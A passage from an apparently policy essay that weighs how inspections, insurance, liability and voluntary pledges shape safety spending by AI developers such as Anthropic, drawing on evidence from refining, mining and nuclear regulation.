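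A developer that pauses alone can lose its place in the market, but hosting evaluators does little commercial harm unless they find a problem. The two decisions are therefore consistent with a company that will accept scrutiny but won't fall behind its competitors. The evaluators could still do more for safety than the pledge did, because under the pledge Anthropic alone decided whether its safeguards were adequate, and outsiders working inside the company can notice when they aren't. INPO's inspection teams did something similar at reactors, but INPO could take its findings to the NRC, which could shut down a plant. How much the evaluators help depends largely on whom they can tell and whether Anthropic can remove them.

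Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. Amodei noted that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models trail by six to twelve months. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses almost half the lead.

Amodei's proposals on waiting periods give a rough idea of how much competition matters. He wants a law that makes developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If both figures reflect what he thinks is sensible, competition cuts the wait to between a sixth and a quarter of what he would accept if his rivals had to wait too.

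Anthropic also joined other companies in signing an agreement with President Trump on September 29 to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The closest precedent is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-policing program, whose members apparently cut pollution no faster than nonmembers in its first decade.

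Critics also doubt these efforts because they think the amount Anthropic spends on safety matters less than how fast it builds AI. Days before Anthropic went public, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Some safety researchers who have left Anthropic argue that it pushed the whole industry toward having AI build more capable AI.

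### Where the comparison fails

Refinery operators know fairly well how much a dollar of prevention reduces risk, because engineers have a century of experience with equipment such as relief valves. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much another billion dollars would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there has been no such catastrophe to learn from. If the money achieved little, a cost-minimizing developer would be right not to spend it, and the only effective precaution would be to build more slowly. A delay may not be counted as safety spending, even when it costs the developer more than all its other precautions.

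AI also changes faster than rules do. Illinois's audits start in 2028, by which time developers will have replaced today's models several times. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year federal block on state AI rules for the same reason, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The NRC could spend years deciding on filtered vents because the reactors stayed the same during that time.

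More safety work pays for itself in AI than in refining. Customers want models that follow instructions, and they will pay for skill at finding security flaws. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* predicts that cyber defense will become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers will probably spend freely on this kind of safety without outside pressure. They have less reason to pay for work that customers don't notice, such as checking whether a model would misbehave in rare circumstances, so outside pressure should focus on that work.

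Having few developers can both help and hurt safety spending. Each has a large share of the market and so keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research, and a handful of chief executives could in principle agree to slow down. But the reward for being first is larger than any in refining. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

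A lack of money limits safety spending less at AI developers than it did at small airlines. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and its founders control just over half of the votes on ordinary matters, which protects them from shareholders who want quick profits. AI developers are more like the metal mines, where injuries rose with prices, because a developer whose sales grow 45% in a quarter loses a great deal by moving its best engineers from its next model to safety work.

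### Ranking the levers

The table below ranks levers by how strong the evidence is that they change what firms in hazardous industries do. The last column gives the main reason each might work less well for AI.

| Lever | Best evidence from hazardous industries | Main doubt for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspections backed by penalties | Injuries fell about 9% after random selection for inspection in California | Inspectors may not be able to see the danger |
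| 2. Required cover priced by risk | Fewer orphan wells in Texas and fewer leaking fuel tanks in Michigan | No loss record, and the harm could exceed any pool |
| 3. Liability for harm to third parties | Emissions rose when a court ruling shielded parent companies | Victims often can't trace the harm |
| 4. Learning from accidents | Coal mines became safer after deaths and disasters, though studies disagree on which mines | Models change before the lessons settle |
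| 5. Losses of sales and share value | Small on average when the victims are strangers | Revenue kept growing after the 2026 incidents |
| 6. Voluntary programs | Conflicting results for Responsible Care | Each developer fears falling behind |

The gap between the first two rows is small. The California study has the better design, but it measured ordinary injuries. Boomhower's study of Texas also found fewer blowouts, which are closer to the accidents that matter here. For AI, inspection still belongs first because the other measures depend on it. Insurers need information about a risk to price it, and courts need records to assign blame.

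Trout would probably rank insurance higher, and Schwarcz and Wolff would rank both insurance and liability lower. The technology industry's main objection is about who makes the rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state requirements cost small firms the most and could lead some to withdraw from strict states. His argument supports a single national standard but doesn't settle how strict it should be.

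Amodei objects to stopping altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. By his estimate of how far China is behind, a six-week delay at every American developer would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. American developers could therefore take a few such delays without losing it, but a rule that slowed them by a year would need China's agreement or some other way to keep the lead.
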